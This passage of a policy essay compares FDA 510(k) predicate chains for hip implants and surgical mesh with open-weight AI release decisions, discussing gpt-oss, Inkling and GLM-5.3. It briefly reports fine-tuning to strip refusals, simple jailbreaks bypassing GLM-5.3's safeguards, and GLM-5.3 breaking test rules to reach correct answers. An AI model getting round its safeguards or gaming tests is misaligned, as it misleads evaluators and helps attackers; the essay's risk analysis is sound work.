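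FDA files document the later links in the chain of comparisons. The consulting firm Innolitics publishes copies of several, including *PINNACLE METAL-ON-METAL ACETABULAR CUP LINERS*, *DEPUY ASR 300 ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM* and *DEPUY ASR XL MODULAR ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM*. The file on the original ASR hip is DePuy Orthopaedics' *510(k) Summary* (2005).

| FDA clearance | Device | What changed | Diameter of the ball |
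| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2000 | DePuy Pinnacle metal liner | Minor changes to an earlier DePuy liner, to fit a new shell | 28 mm |
| December 2000 | DePuy Pinnacle 36 mm liner | Larger ball | 36 mm |
| 2002 | Wright Transcend, larger sizes | One-piece cup instead of a shell with a separate liner | Over 36 mm |
| August 2005 | DePuy ASR | One-piece cup and a wider range of balls, with the three devices above as predicates | 39–55 mm |
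| January 2008 | DePuy ASR 300 | Three spikes on the outside of the cup | Same as the ASR |
| July 2008 | DePuy ASR XL | Larger cups and balls | 57–63 mm |

Each change had a sensible purpose. In an FDA application that Innolitics also reproduces, Wright, a rival manufacturer, said that a separate liner limited the size of the ball. A one-piece cup had room for a larger ball, which should let the hip move further and make it less likely to dislocate. By 2008, DePuy could describe the ASR XL as a modification "simply being made to add additional cup sizes", and it supplied no clinical data. The largest ball was now more than twice as wide as the one in the first Pinnacle liner, but the application did not name that liner as a predicate, so the FDA did not need to compare the two.

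The baseline also moved too fast for anyone to learn from it. DePuy dated its summary for the ASR XL 25 February 2008, only 26 days after the FDA cleared the ASR 300, one of the XL's predicates. DePuy's ASR and Pinnacle lines even became part of the evidence for each other. The company used Pinnacle liners as predicates for the ASR in 2005, and another file from Innolitics shows that it used the ASR as a predicate for new Pinnacle liners in 2006.

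Ardaugh and colleagues also criticised what they called a "split predicate". The ASR XL's surface, metal-on-metal joint and large ball each resembled a feature of some earlier device, but no earlier device had combined all three, and parts that work well separately can fail together. The Institute of Medicine reported that an internal FDA analysis had found more reports of harm, on average, for devices with more than five predicates, and the ASR XL had seven. Stricter guidance, in force since 2014, requires the comparison with each predicate to meet the whole legal test.

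In some patients, the metal surfaces wore against each other and released tiny particles of cobalt and chromium. *Framing the failure of medical implants* describes unexplained pain and inflammation around the joint, and notes that a hip could be failing even if the patient felt nothing. In 2007, the year before the FDA cleared the XL, Australia's joint registry reported high rates of repeat surgery with ASR hips. In 2010, the registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of ASR XL patients needed another operation within five years, compared with about 3% of all hip replacement patients.

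DePuy withdrew the hip in Australia in 2009, citing falling demand, and recalled it worldwide in 2010. In May 2011, the FDA ordered all makers of metal-on-metal hips to study how the devices performed in patients (Pew Charitable Trusts, *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants*, 2012). The failures continued for years. Jin, Ran and colleagues followed 74 patients at a Chinese hospital for an average of just over seven years, and 18 needed repeat surgery (*The 10-year outcomes of the ASR XL Acetabular System*, 2019).

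This history shows how a dangerous device can reach the market through comparison with earlier ones, but it doesn't show that each device in the chain was worse than the one before. Nobody measured each device's rate of repeat surgery before using it as the comparison for the next, and a single change may have caused most of the harm. The hips of the 1970s were also bad, so even a perfect comparison with them would not have protected patients. A trial against the ordinary modern hips that patients would otherwise have received in 2008 would have been a far stricter test. Ardaugh and colleagues think such a trial might have exposed the problem, since the difference showed up in the Australian registry after nine months.

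### The family tree of surgical mesh

Shapiro considers the use of 510(k) for class III devices a transitional problem that is irrelevant to how well the route works for the devices it now mainly covers. That is a reasonable reply to the hip case, but it doesn't apply to surgical mesh, which the FDA had put in class II. Surgeons implant these sheets of material to reinforce weak tissue, for example after a hernia.

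Zargar and Carr (2018), in *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, examined all 77 meshes that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015. A typical mesh had only one direct predicate but 33 ancestors over about seven generations, and one mesh had 165 ancestors. Of the 74 meshes whose files identified a predicate, 52 could be traced back to meshes sold before 1976. The rest could be traced only as far as devices with missing records. One old product, Mersilene Mesh, had 183 descendants.

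Zargar and Carr then looked for ancestors that manufacturers had recalled because flaws in design or materials had caused serious harm. They found three, and 12 of the 74 new meshes (16%) descended from at least one of them. The recalled meshes had been on the market for three to five years before the recalls, long enough for other manufacturers to cite them. The recalls did not affect clearances that already depended on those meshes.

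A mesh descended from a flawed one may not have the same flaw, because the manufacturer may have changed the part that failed. Zargar and Carr concede that it is hard to say how much of a defect passes from one device to the next. Their stronger finding is that the public files of the 11 meshes with more than 100 descendants each contained no clinical data.

Chains of predicates are hard to trace. Robles (2021), in *Mapping the Predicate Chain of 510(k) Devices*, used software to search FDA documents for the chains behind 532 orthopaedic devices cleared in 2020. He could identify the direct predicates of 99% of the devices, but could trace the chain completely through three links for only 34% and through four for 9%. Documents for devices cleared before 1996 were rarely available. The Institute of Medicine found in 2011 that the FDA itself could not trace the decisions on which its current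 clearances rested. An assessor trying to add up the differences along a chain, as statisticians can with drug trials, would usually run out of records before reaching the first device.

### What recalls reveal about predicates

Two studies published in the medical journal JAMA in January 2023 tested whether problems with a predicate predict problems with the device that cites it. Both used recalls as the measure of problems. The FDA ranks recalls by severity, and the most serious are for devices with a reasonable chance of causing death or serious harm to health.

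Alexander Everhart and colleagues analysed 35,176 devices that the FDA had cleared between 2003 and 2018. About 11% were later recalled in one of the two more serious categories. According to Medical Xpress' *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls* (2023), a device that cited three or more predicates with ongoing recalls was about 81% more likely to be recalled than one whose predicates had none. If the usual chance of a recall is 11%, an 81% increase would raise it to about 20%. Devices with several predicates or newer predicates also had more recalls.

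The other study began with 156 devices that had the most serious kind of recall between 2017 and 2021. Schmitt (2023), in *Expert*, reported that about 44% of them had used a predicate with the same kind of recall. That figure means little by itself, because it doesn't show how often devices without a recall cite such predicates. But the researchers also concluded that devices whose predicates had a known history of these recalls were at substantially higher risk.

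Neither result shows that the predicate caused the later recall. Suppose infusion pumps often need recalls because they are complicated and hospitals watch them closely. A new pump has to cite a device with the same intended use, so it will probably cite a recalled pump and later be recalled itself, even if it inherited no flaw. Recall rates vary by type of device. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices Cleared Through the FDA 510(k)* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 6.2% for plastic surgery devices cleared between 2008 and 2023, well below the 11% that Everhart and colleagues found for devices of all kinds. Researchers can adjust for the type of device, but other shared causes may remain, such as a manufacturer with poor quality control that cites its own earlier products.

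Eric Henry, an industry adviser whom Schmitt interviewed, also objected that a company may have to recall a predicate because of a change it made after the newer device had copied the design. He added that many recalls are corrections, after which the product stays on the market. Henry still thought manufacturers should treat the studies as a warning and keep monitoring the devices they had used as predicates.

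Even a proven causal link would explain only some recalls. In Everhart and colleagues' data, 6.1% of the recalled devices cited a predicate that had also been recalled. Both studies also looked mainly at single steps in a chain. To learn whether risk grows along a chain, researchers would have to track the rate of harm over several generations of the same type of device, and the missing records make that difficult.

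Comparing recalls between the two routes to market is even less informative, because the FDA requires full premarket approval for the riskiest devices. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* summarises a study by Diana Zuckerman and colleagues, which found that 80 of the 113 most serious recalls from 2005 to 2009 involved 510(k) devices. That is 71%, but about 98% of reviewed devices take this route. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) compared 28,556 devices and found that the recall rate over time was 2.7 times as high for devices with full premarket approval as for 510(k) devices, and 7.3 times as high for the most serious recalls.

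There is less evidence on medical devices that use AI. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that 43 of 903 such devices had been recalled, half of them within about 14 months of authorisation. Most of the recalled devices had come through the 510(k) route, as most AI devices do. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* also found that recalls were uncommon and tended to come early, and that most involved products without clinical validation. Neither study traced the devices' predicates, so the early failures could be due to weak testing of individual products rather than faults inherited from earlier devices. But if a developer can produce a new version in a few months, several generations could follow before a fault in the first is found.

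### Why many experts still defend comparison

At the FDA's request, the Institute of Medicine reviewed the 510(k) route. It concluded in 2011 that the route could not ensure devices were safe and effective, and recommended scrapping it. Shapiro rejects this conclusion. He compares the system to common law, in which judges decide a new case by reference to earlier ones, and their decision then guides later cases.

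His main argument is efficiency. Suppose a company adds a new coating to an established type of knee implant and proves in laboratory and animal tests that the coating does no harm. When a competitor proposes a slightly different coating, the FDA can concentrate on the difference between the two instead of reviewing coated knee implants from scratch. Manufacturers can also predict what the agency will want, and newer devices become available as baselines without anyone having to rewrite a standard. Congress tried the alternative in 1976, when it planned performance standards for hundreds of types of device, but the FDA never wrote most of them.

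Shapiro also points out that the FDA does reject comparisons between devices that are too different. When a company wanted to compare its machines for extracting stem cells from fat with machines that collected cells from blood and bone marrow, the agency ruled that the uses were different, and a court upheld the decision.

Other defenders think critics overstate the importance of devices from before 1976. Kessler and Phillips (2010), in *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process*, note that direct comparisons with these devices had become unusual. Zargar and Carr's results support this, since only one of the recent meshes cited such a device directly. But of the 52 meshes they could trace to a pre-1976 device, 28 reached one within two or three generations. Citing a newer predicate makes the link to an old device less visible, but doesn't necessarily add any evidence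 from patients.

In *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process*, the FDA describes its reviews as comprehensive, covering laboratory and other non-clinical data, and clinical data where appropriate. The average submission has more than doubled in length since 2009, to over 1,000 pages. The agency has also prevented manufacturers from using 1,758 devices as predicates since 1976, with 84% of those decisions made after the start of 2012. It can move a whole type of device into class III, as it set out to do in 2014 for mesh used to repair pelvic organ prolapse. Manufacturers of such mesh then have to prove that each product is safe, including those already on sale.

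Reclassification is the more important of these safeguards for a chain. A longer submission can make the comparison with the predicate more reliable, but it may give no reason to think the predicate was safe. Reclassification ends the reliance on predicates altogether. However, the FDA usually needs evidence of harm before it reclassifies a device, and by then patients may have had it in their bodies for years.

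The FDA also reports that less than 2% of 510(k) devices have a recall in the two more serious categories each year, and that this rate has not increased for more than a decade. This is consistent with Everhart and colleagues' 11%, which covers many years per device. A steady recall rate is some evidence against rapid, widespread baseline creep, but weaker evidence against a slow loss of quality, because a device slightly worse than its predecessor will rarely cause enough trouble to prompt a recall.

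Comparison therefore suits devices whose important failures show up in laboratory tests or early in use. A reviewer can learn a lot about a new syringe by testing it beside an old one. Artificial hips and surgical meshes stay in the body for years, and some of their worst failures come from wear or reactions that a short test can miss.

### Newer predicates or better-known ones

In November 2018, the FDA announced plans to make manufacturers rely on more modern predicates. It considered publishing a list of newly cleared devices that had relied on predicates more than ten years old. The agency reasoned that patients should benefit from recent improvements, and that a manufacturer doesn't have to match those improvements if it can choose a 30-year-old predicate.

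By contrast, Everhart and colleagues found that devices with newer predicates had more recalls, and suggested that people may understand the safety of newer predicates less well. For example, an artificial hip that begins to fail in its sixth year will look excellent after four. Zargar and Carr found that, on average, direct predicates for mesh had entered the market only about four and a half years before the meshes that cited them, while the flawed meshes took three to five years to be recalled. A manufacturer could therefore easily cite a mesh just before its defects became known.

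Both sides have identified a real danger. An old predicate can lock in an outdated level of safety, and a new one can pass on a defect that nobody has noticed yet. Which is worse depends on how quickly the technology improves and how slowly its failures appear. After reading public comments on its plan, the FDA accepted this. In *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023), it noted that an older implant may have years of evidence behind it, whereas newer software may have better protection against hackers. It dropped age as the main criterion and proposed that manufacturers should prefer a predicate that:

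- the FDA cleared on the basis of well-established test methods;
- meets or exceeds expectations for safety and performance;
- has no unresolved safety problems arising from its design or use;
- has had no recall related to its design.

The FDA published this guidance as a draft on 7 September 2023, and the version on its website is still marked "Draft – Not for Implementation". Even a final version would contain only recommendations. Manufacturers could still use any predicate the law allows, and the test of substantial equivalence would stay the same.

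The proposal would probably steer manufacturers away from predicates with known defects, but it can't do much about unknown ones. The FDA received DePuy's application for the ASR XL in April 2008, less than ten weeks after clearing the ASR 300. The ASR 300 had not had time to acquire a bad record, so the two criteria about safety problems and recalls would have been easy to meet. For implants, a minimum period of use would help more, like the two years that French rules require of a reference tramway. But two years would have been too short for the recalled meshes, and a longer period would delay the spread of real improvements.

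Manufacturers do not have to tell the FDA that a predicate has an ongoing recall. Everhart and colleagues want them to report it and explain why the new device does not have the same problem. This would add little burden and keep useful predicates available. Ardaugh and colleagues go further and call for more clinical trials and a public register of withdrawn devices that gives the reason for each withdrawal.

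Regulators could also stop using predicates. Kessler and Phillips describe the European Union's approach in 2010, under which each device had to satisfy a set of essential principles regardless of what was already on the market. Manufacturers had to reduce risks in line with the current state of the art, so the standard could rise as knowledge improved. But surgeons in England and Wales, then under EU rules, also implanted ASR hips, and their patients' repeat operations led to the worldwide recall. Fixed principles remove the chain of comparisons, but regulators still need evidence from patients to know whether a device meets them.

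## Open-weight AI models judged against earlier open-weight models

Developers can't recall an open-weight AI model the way DePuy could recall its hip implants, because everyone who has downloaded the model keeps a working copy. They also generally don't need an agency's permission to publish one. Each developer decides for itself whether a new model would add to the risk or only match what attackers can already download, and whatever it publishes becomes part of the baseline that other developers use.

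### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the less capable gpt-oss-20b. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked before the release whether attackers could train the larger model further until it reached what OpenAI calls High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. In biology, that means giving novices meaningful extra help to create known biological threats. The company also asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. OpenAI therefore used both a limit on capability and a baseline that moves as new open models are released.

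Earlier developers had mostly reported how often their models refused harmful requests, which reveals little about a model whose refusals users can remove. OpenAI's researchers instead built the most dangerous version of gpt-oss they could and kept it private. Assuming a skilled attacker with at least a million dollars' worth of computing power, they trained the model to stop refusing and then to perform as well as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* compares the biology version with three open models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below High capability.

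| Biology test | Compared with other open models | Compared with o3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Practical knowledge that experts rarely write down | About level with Kimi K2 | One point better |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 | Worse |
| Long written answers about biological threats | No clear difference from any of the three | Worse |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Clearly better | Worse |
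| Four tests by the non-profit SecureBio, on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 | About the same |

When gpt-oss was tested without the extra training and web browsing, at least one other open model scored the same or nearly the same on most of OpenAI's biology tests. The researchers concluded that gpt-oss "may marginally increase biological capabilities" compared with other open models, but did not substantially advance those capabilities. In cybersecurity, where they compared gpt-oss only with o3, the extra training made little difference. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, and no model could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group agreed that gpt-oss had not reached High capability in either field, and the company released it.

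The comparison erred on the side of caution in one way. OpenAI gave gpt-oss extra training and tools but tested the rival open models without the same training, so it underestimated what attackers could already do with those rivals. Other weaknesses could have made gpt-oss look safer than it was. The researchers had little specialised training data and used fairly simple tools, and on some tests the margin of error was several points wide. Tests with such a wide margin can miss a small increase in risk, as could the trial of two buses that failed 10 and 15 test runs.

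The baseline also changed while OpenAI was measuring against it. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis, so SecureBio could compare gpt-oss only with the older DeepSeek model. If the comparison had been made a few weeks later, gpt-oss might have looked like a smaller advance, even though it would have been no safer.

OpenAI's researchers advised developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases could otherwise bring open models to high or critical capability without any single release being a clear jump. They also thought even small open models might reach High capability if progress continued at a similar pace.

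The High threshold provides some protection against such a series. But if its term "extra help" means help beyond what novices can get from existing open models, the threshold becomes harder to reach with each release. Anthropic closed a similar loophole in its policy by using the AI of 2023 as the baseline.

### What Thinking Machines asked about Inkling

By July 2026, when the American company Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling and Inkling-Small, open models were far more capable. Neither model was among the most capable in the world. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) explains that Thinking Machines therefore mainly asked whether publishing them would add material risk beyond that posed by existing open-weight models.

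Thinking Machines called a finding that a model does not advance dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient". A model can make misuse easier even if it is no more capable than its rivals. The company therefore also considered whether people could do harm more easily with Inkling because it was accessible, easy to customise, and able to work with images and sound as well as text.

The company tested the models in three ways:

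- Its own staff tested knowledge of dangerous subjects and the ability to apply it, responses to harmful requests, and behaviour when the models used tools. One set of tests covered 17 languages and included text, images and audio.
- Four outside organisations tested Inkling before its release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for dangerous help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage.
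- A further study trained the models to bring out their worst-case capabilities, as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss.

Thinking Machines found that its internal test results for Inkling were "in line with other open-weight models" and concluded that releasing the model was unlikely to add material risk. The company asked a better question than OpenAI, whose researchers judged marginal risk by test scores alone, though they admitted that ease of training and running a model might also matter. But Thinking Machines' account of its internal tests gives no scores and does not name the comparison models, so outsiders have little to check.

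A model could also be better at hacking in July 2026 than a year earlier and still be in line with other open models. In August 2025, OpenAI's researchers thought that even the best models were well below expert hackers and struggled with complex attacks. In June 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged it to be about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from that February. Two developers could therefore use the same reasoning a year apart and accept very different levels of capability. This does not make the decision on Inkling wrong, since attackers would still have had GLM-5.2 if Thinking Machines had kept its model private.

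### Releases without a comparison of risk

Developers of stronger open models often published less reasoning. CAISI noted that Z.ai had reported no cybersecurity test results of its own for GLM-5.2. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that Meta released its most advanced models in 2025 without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework.

Lawfare quotes the Chinese company Moonshot AI as saying that Kimi K3, its 2026 model, "still trails the most powerful proprietary models". This comparison of capability is a poor guide to marginal risk, because the makers of closed models can screen requests and suspend accounts. Attackers may therefore get help from an open model that they could not get from a more capable closed one.

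Z.ai published detailed scores for GLM-5.3, which followed in August. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, includes three tests of hacking ability. CyberGym tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities in software, and the other two test whether it can exploit them.

| Model | Weights | CyberGym score | ExploitGym tasks solved in six hours (of 869) | ExploitBench score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
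| GLM-5.2 | Open | 77.2 | 39 | 24.4 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 80.0 | 70 | 32.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 84.5 | 130 | 54.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 78.1 | 120 | 40.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 83.8 | 247 | 78.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 83.6 | 293 | 76.5 |

GLM-5.3 solved nearly twice as many ExploitGym tasks as Kimi K3 and more than three times as many as GLM-5.2, so these figures would not support an argument that it only matched existing open models. The card presents the increase as an achievement and adds that cyber capability developed "faster than we expected" during training. It does not argue that the release adds little risk.

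Z.ai treated the model as dangerous enough to delay. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that at first only selected security partners would have access, in controlled environments. The company published the weights after two weeks of evaluation with these partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A delay gives defenders some time to prepare before the weights become public, but it does not compare the model's risk with a baseline.

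GLM-5.3 would probably have failed a sensible comparison with earlier open models, so its release is not strictly an example of baseline creep. But it still raised the baseline for later developers. A developer with a slightly weaker model can now truthfully report that the model does not advance the capabilities of open models. That argument is strong because of GLM-5.3's release, which nobody justified in the same way.

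Commentators have extended the argument to closed models. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, discussed whether restrictions on Claude Mythos Preview still made sense. Anthropic had restricted access in April because the model could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself.

### Why equal capability can still mean more risk

When a medical device turns out to be dangerous, its manufacturer can stop selling it and doctors can stop using it. An open-weight model spreads too fast to be withdrawn this way. The website Hugging Face counted more than 410,000 downloads of GLM-5.3 in one month and lists 37 compressed versions of it. Deleting the original page would not affect any of those copies.

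Mistakes do far more harm when a model's weights are open. Suppose a developer misses a flaw that lets criminals defraud ten people a week. If the developer runs the model on its own servers and fixes the flaw after two weeks, there are 20 victims. If criminals have downloaded the model and use it for three years, there are 1,560. So even if two developers were equally likely to make this mistake, the one releasing open weights would need a much larger margin of safety.

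A model can also become more dangerous after its release. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by further training the base model it had used for GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from that training. Another group with considerable skill and computing power could in principle have downloaded GLM-5.2 and attempted something similar. A test of GLM-5.2 as published would have missed this potential. OpenAI tried to measure such potential in gpt-oss and found little in cybersecurity, but the result for one model is a poor guide to the next.

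Because old models remain available, attackers can also combine them with new ones. Suppose an attack has two stages, and model A succeeds 90% of the time at the first stage and 30% at the second, while model B has the opposite strengths. Either model alone would complete 27% of attacks. If A is already public, a developer could report that B is no more capable overall. But an attacker who used A for the first stage and B for the second would succeed 81% of the time.

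A lower price can also raise risk, because attackers can afford more attempts. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 cost roughly half as much to run as closed models of similar ability. If each attempt at an attack has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who can afford 50 attempts has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. At half the price, the same budget pays for 100 attempts and raises the chance to about 63%. Repeated attempts help less against a live system, where they may alert its owner, than against software that attackers can study privately.

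How easy a model is to use determines how many people can try to misuse it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that only well-resourced groups can run and adapt the largest models. A later model that had the same scores but ran on a laptop would therefore be available to many more potential attackers. Removing safeguards may also require expertise, but once one team has removed them and published the result, ordinary users can download a model that no longer refuses.

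None of these effects would show up in a table of capability scores. A marginal assessment could include them, as Thinking Machines tried to do, but the developer would have to estimate how people will use a model that it cannot monitor.

### Whether earlier releases should count as the baseline

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, which researchers at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published in February 2025, offers a way out of this chain. It recommends judging increases in risk against "appropriate base cases", and its warning about exponential growth is a reason to avoid any base case that each new model can raise. For open weights, this implies that a release should not depend on comparison with earlier releases. The developer would instead have to show that its model stayed below a limit set in advance, with a safety margin for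 estimation errors. The researchers want many groups to help set such limits, not just the companies that must obey them.

Özcan and colleagues reject the argument from precedent and want decisions about openness to depend on demonstrated safety instead of "ideology, precedent, or commercial pressure". They observe that one company can freely publish a model of a kind that another considers too dangerous to release. If precedent counted, the less cautious company's release would justify similar releases by everyone else.

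It may be impossible to demonstrate that capable models are safe. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger as telling Canadian legislators that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Even after extensive tests, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. A strict rule requiring developers to demonstrate safety could therefore block almost every advanced open model, including some that would add no risk.

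There is little to gain from demanding proof that a model is safe if several open models are already better at every dangerous task, as cheap to run and as easy to adapt. But if a model would set a new record for open models on any dangerous task, as GLM-5.3 did, the developer can't justify publishing it by pointing to an earlier release. The developer then needs another argument that publication is safe. If it can't make one, that is a good reason to wait, because it can always publish later.

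The Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework, which Z.ai and Concordia AI published in November 2026, combines a relative comparison with an absolute limit on risk. It advises developers to compare a new model with existing tools and closed models, and considers the added risk minimal if the model only reproduces capabilities that are already cheap and easy to obtain. But it also says that a model should be fully open only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even after malicious users have modified the model. If risks are tolerable only with extra protection, the developer should restrict or stage the release.

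The framework also recommends stricter capability limits for open models than for closed ones. Under the framework, developers should weigh where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what an expert could make it do, and how well society could withstand the harm. Better defences can therefore justify changing a limit, since they may make the same model safe to release later. The existence of another dangerous model does not reduce the harm.

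The framework sets the level of scrutiny by comparing a model with the best closed models, a weakness because the result can depend on the test. On CyberGym, GLM-5.3 scored higher than both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which would call for the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit. On ExploitGym, it solved fewer than half as many tasks as GPT-5.6 Sol, which could justify much lighter checks. A developer allowed to choose the test could therefore avoid closer scrutiny. Using the most worrying result would be safer, since attackers can use whichever of the model's abilities is strongest.

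The framework cites GLM-5.3's staged release as an example of good practice. Giving partners early access was better than publishing immediately, but a staged release reduces the final risk only if the early stages can lead to a decision not to publish, or if defenders have enough time to act on what they learn.

### What happened after GLM-5.3

On 29 September 2026, about a month after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, Anthropic released an analysis of the model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers concluded that GLM-5.3 had significantly increased the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors, but acknowledged that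 defenders could benefit too.

GLM-5.3 also came close to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld, at building working exploits. It succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). A gap that small could easily be due to chance.

Critics question Anthropic's motives because the company sells access to closed models and would gain from restrictions on free competitors. *When guardrails go wrong* accuses such companies of stepping up their lobbying as open models catch up. Supporters of open models have interests too. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) describes a dispute between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who favours caution, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, who wants the United States to develop more open models.

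Commercial interest is a reason to look for independent evidence, and there is some on capability. CAISI's own assessment, already published, ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the security company Irregular also saw the model succeed at multi-stage attacks. In separate tests, however, the model broke the rules to reach some correct answers, so high scores may overstate its skill.

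Evidence of a model's capabilities does not show that it has caused harm. On 6 October, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the feared disaster had not happened, since there was little public evidence that much had changed more than a month after the release. He suggested that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos itself had leaked in April, with more security incidents but no sudden leap in risk.

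Later that month, developers and researchers disclosed a wave of critical vulnerabilities in widely used software, including GitLab, and some people began calling it "Black October". The cryptocurrency exchange Binance then paused withdrawals after a suspected theft. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his earlier view but said he was nervous about it. He conceded that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period in which the whole software industry would have to change how it worked. He also gave more credit to those in the AI safety community who had predicted instability but not catastrophe.

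Lambert gives a good reason not to treat every vulnerability as an attack. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from anyone who opened it in Firefox. The flaw in Firefox is serious, but a criminal would still have to set up such a site, attract visitors and steal something valuable before the browser's developers fixed it.

His earlier argument, which relied on the lack of attacks publicly linked to GLM-5.3, was weaker. When attackers run a model on their own computers, its developer cannot see them, and investigators may find nothing that identifies the model. One would therefore expect a lack of publicly linked attacks whether few or many had happened. The events of October are similarly weak evidence of harm from the model, because people using closed models also find vulnerabilities, and a disclosure often means that a defender found the flaw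 first.

### Whether the chain has raised total risk

None of this evidence shows that total risk has risen because developers compared each open model with the last. To establish that, researchers would need to show that harm has increased, that open models caused part of the increase, and that developers would have withheld some of those models if they had used a different baseline. So far, there is good evidence only that open models have become more capable.

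Much of that increase reflects progress in AI as a whole. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates how many months open models trail the best closed models in cybersecurity. The gap was 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, and 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2. The midpoint fell by about two and a half months over roughly a year, so open models gained about as much ability in that year as closed models had gained in fourteen and a half months. Keeping the gap constant would have taken twelve months of that progress.

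This rough calculation distinguishes catching up with closed models from keeping pace with them, but the increase from keeping pace could still do harm. Criminals have to get past a closed model's safeguards to use its hacking ability, while anyone who can run an open model can use what it offers. Even if the gap had stayed the same, each release would have put new capabilities beyond any developer's control. The calculation also doesn't show why developers released the models. They might have released them whatever baseline they used, because of competition, commercial strategy or a belief in openness.

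The two releases with the clearest comparative reasoning probably contributed little to the rise in capability. OpenAI's tests suggested that gpt-oss was only slightly ahead of other open models, and Thinking Machines judged Inkling no more dangerous than its rivals. The large increase came with GLM-5.3, and no published comparison justified its release. On present evidence, marginal risk assessments look more like a weak defence against rising capability than the cause of it, because they let careful developers accept whatever baseline less careful ones have created.

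Developers could still create the kind of chain OpenAI's researchers warned about if they start using GLM-5.3 as the baseline for a series of models that are each slightly better at exploitation. Outsiders could detect this by testing every major open model on the same set of tasks and publishing the results as a continuous series. They would also need to record the cost of each successful attack, since attacks could become much cheaper even if measured capability stayed the same.

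### Whether defences improve fast enough

Supporters of open models reply that more capable models need not raise risk, because defenders also improve between releases. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave trusted defenders access through Project Glasswing. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 was available. When defenders fix a flaw, attackers can no longer exploit it on updated systems, however good their model is.

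Defenders can use open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Another expert quoted in the article calls this overstated. Defenders have to protect every weak point, while an attacker needs only one. Zhang cites early polling in which experts leaned towards expecting attackers to benefit more, at least in the short term.

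The reply is sound in principle, but defences have to improve fast enough to offset what attackers gain. Suppose attackers can use one generation of models to find 100 serious flaws, and defenders fix 80 before anyone exploits them. If attackers can find 200 with the next generation, defenders must fix 180, more than twice as many as before, to hold the risk steady at 20 unfixed flaws. Even then, fixes don't protect people who fail to install them. Lambert notes reports that emergency security teams were already under strain in October, and he takes this as a sign that the system is working. It could also mean that the teams have little capacity left for the next release.

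Success in cybersecurity would not mean that society is protected against biological threats. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but vaccines take far longer to make and distribute. OpenAI's researchers called for broader investment in protecting society against both kinds of threat, because future open models might reach High capability. A developer that relies on better defences to justify a release should therefore show that defences against the particular harm its model could cause will be in place before the weights become public.

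## Whether a rival's weaker safeguards justify lowering one's own

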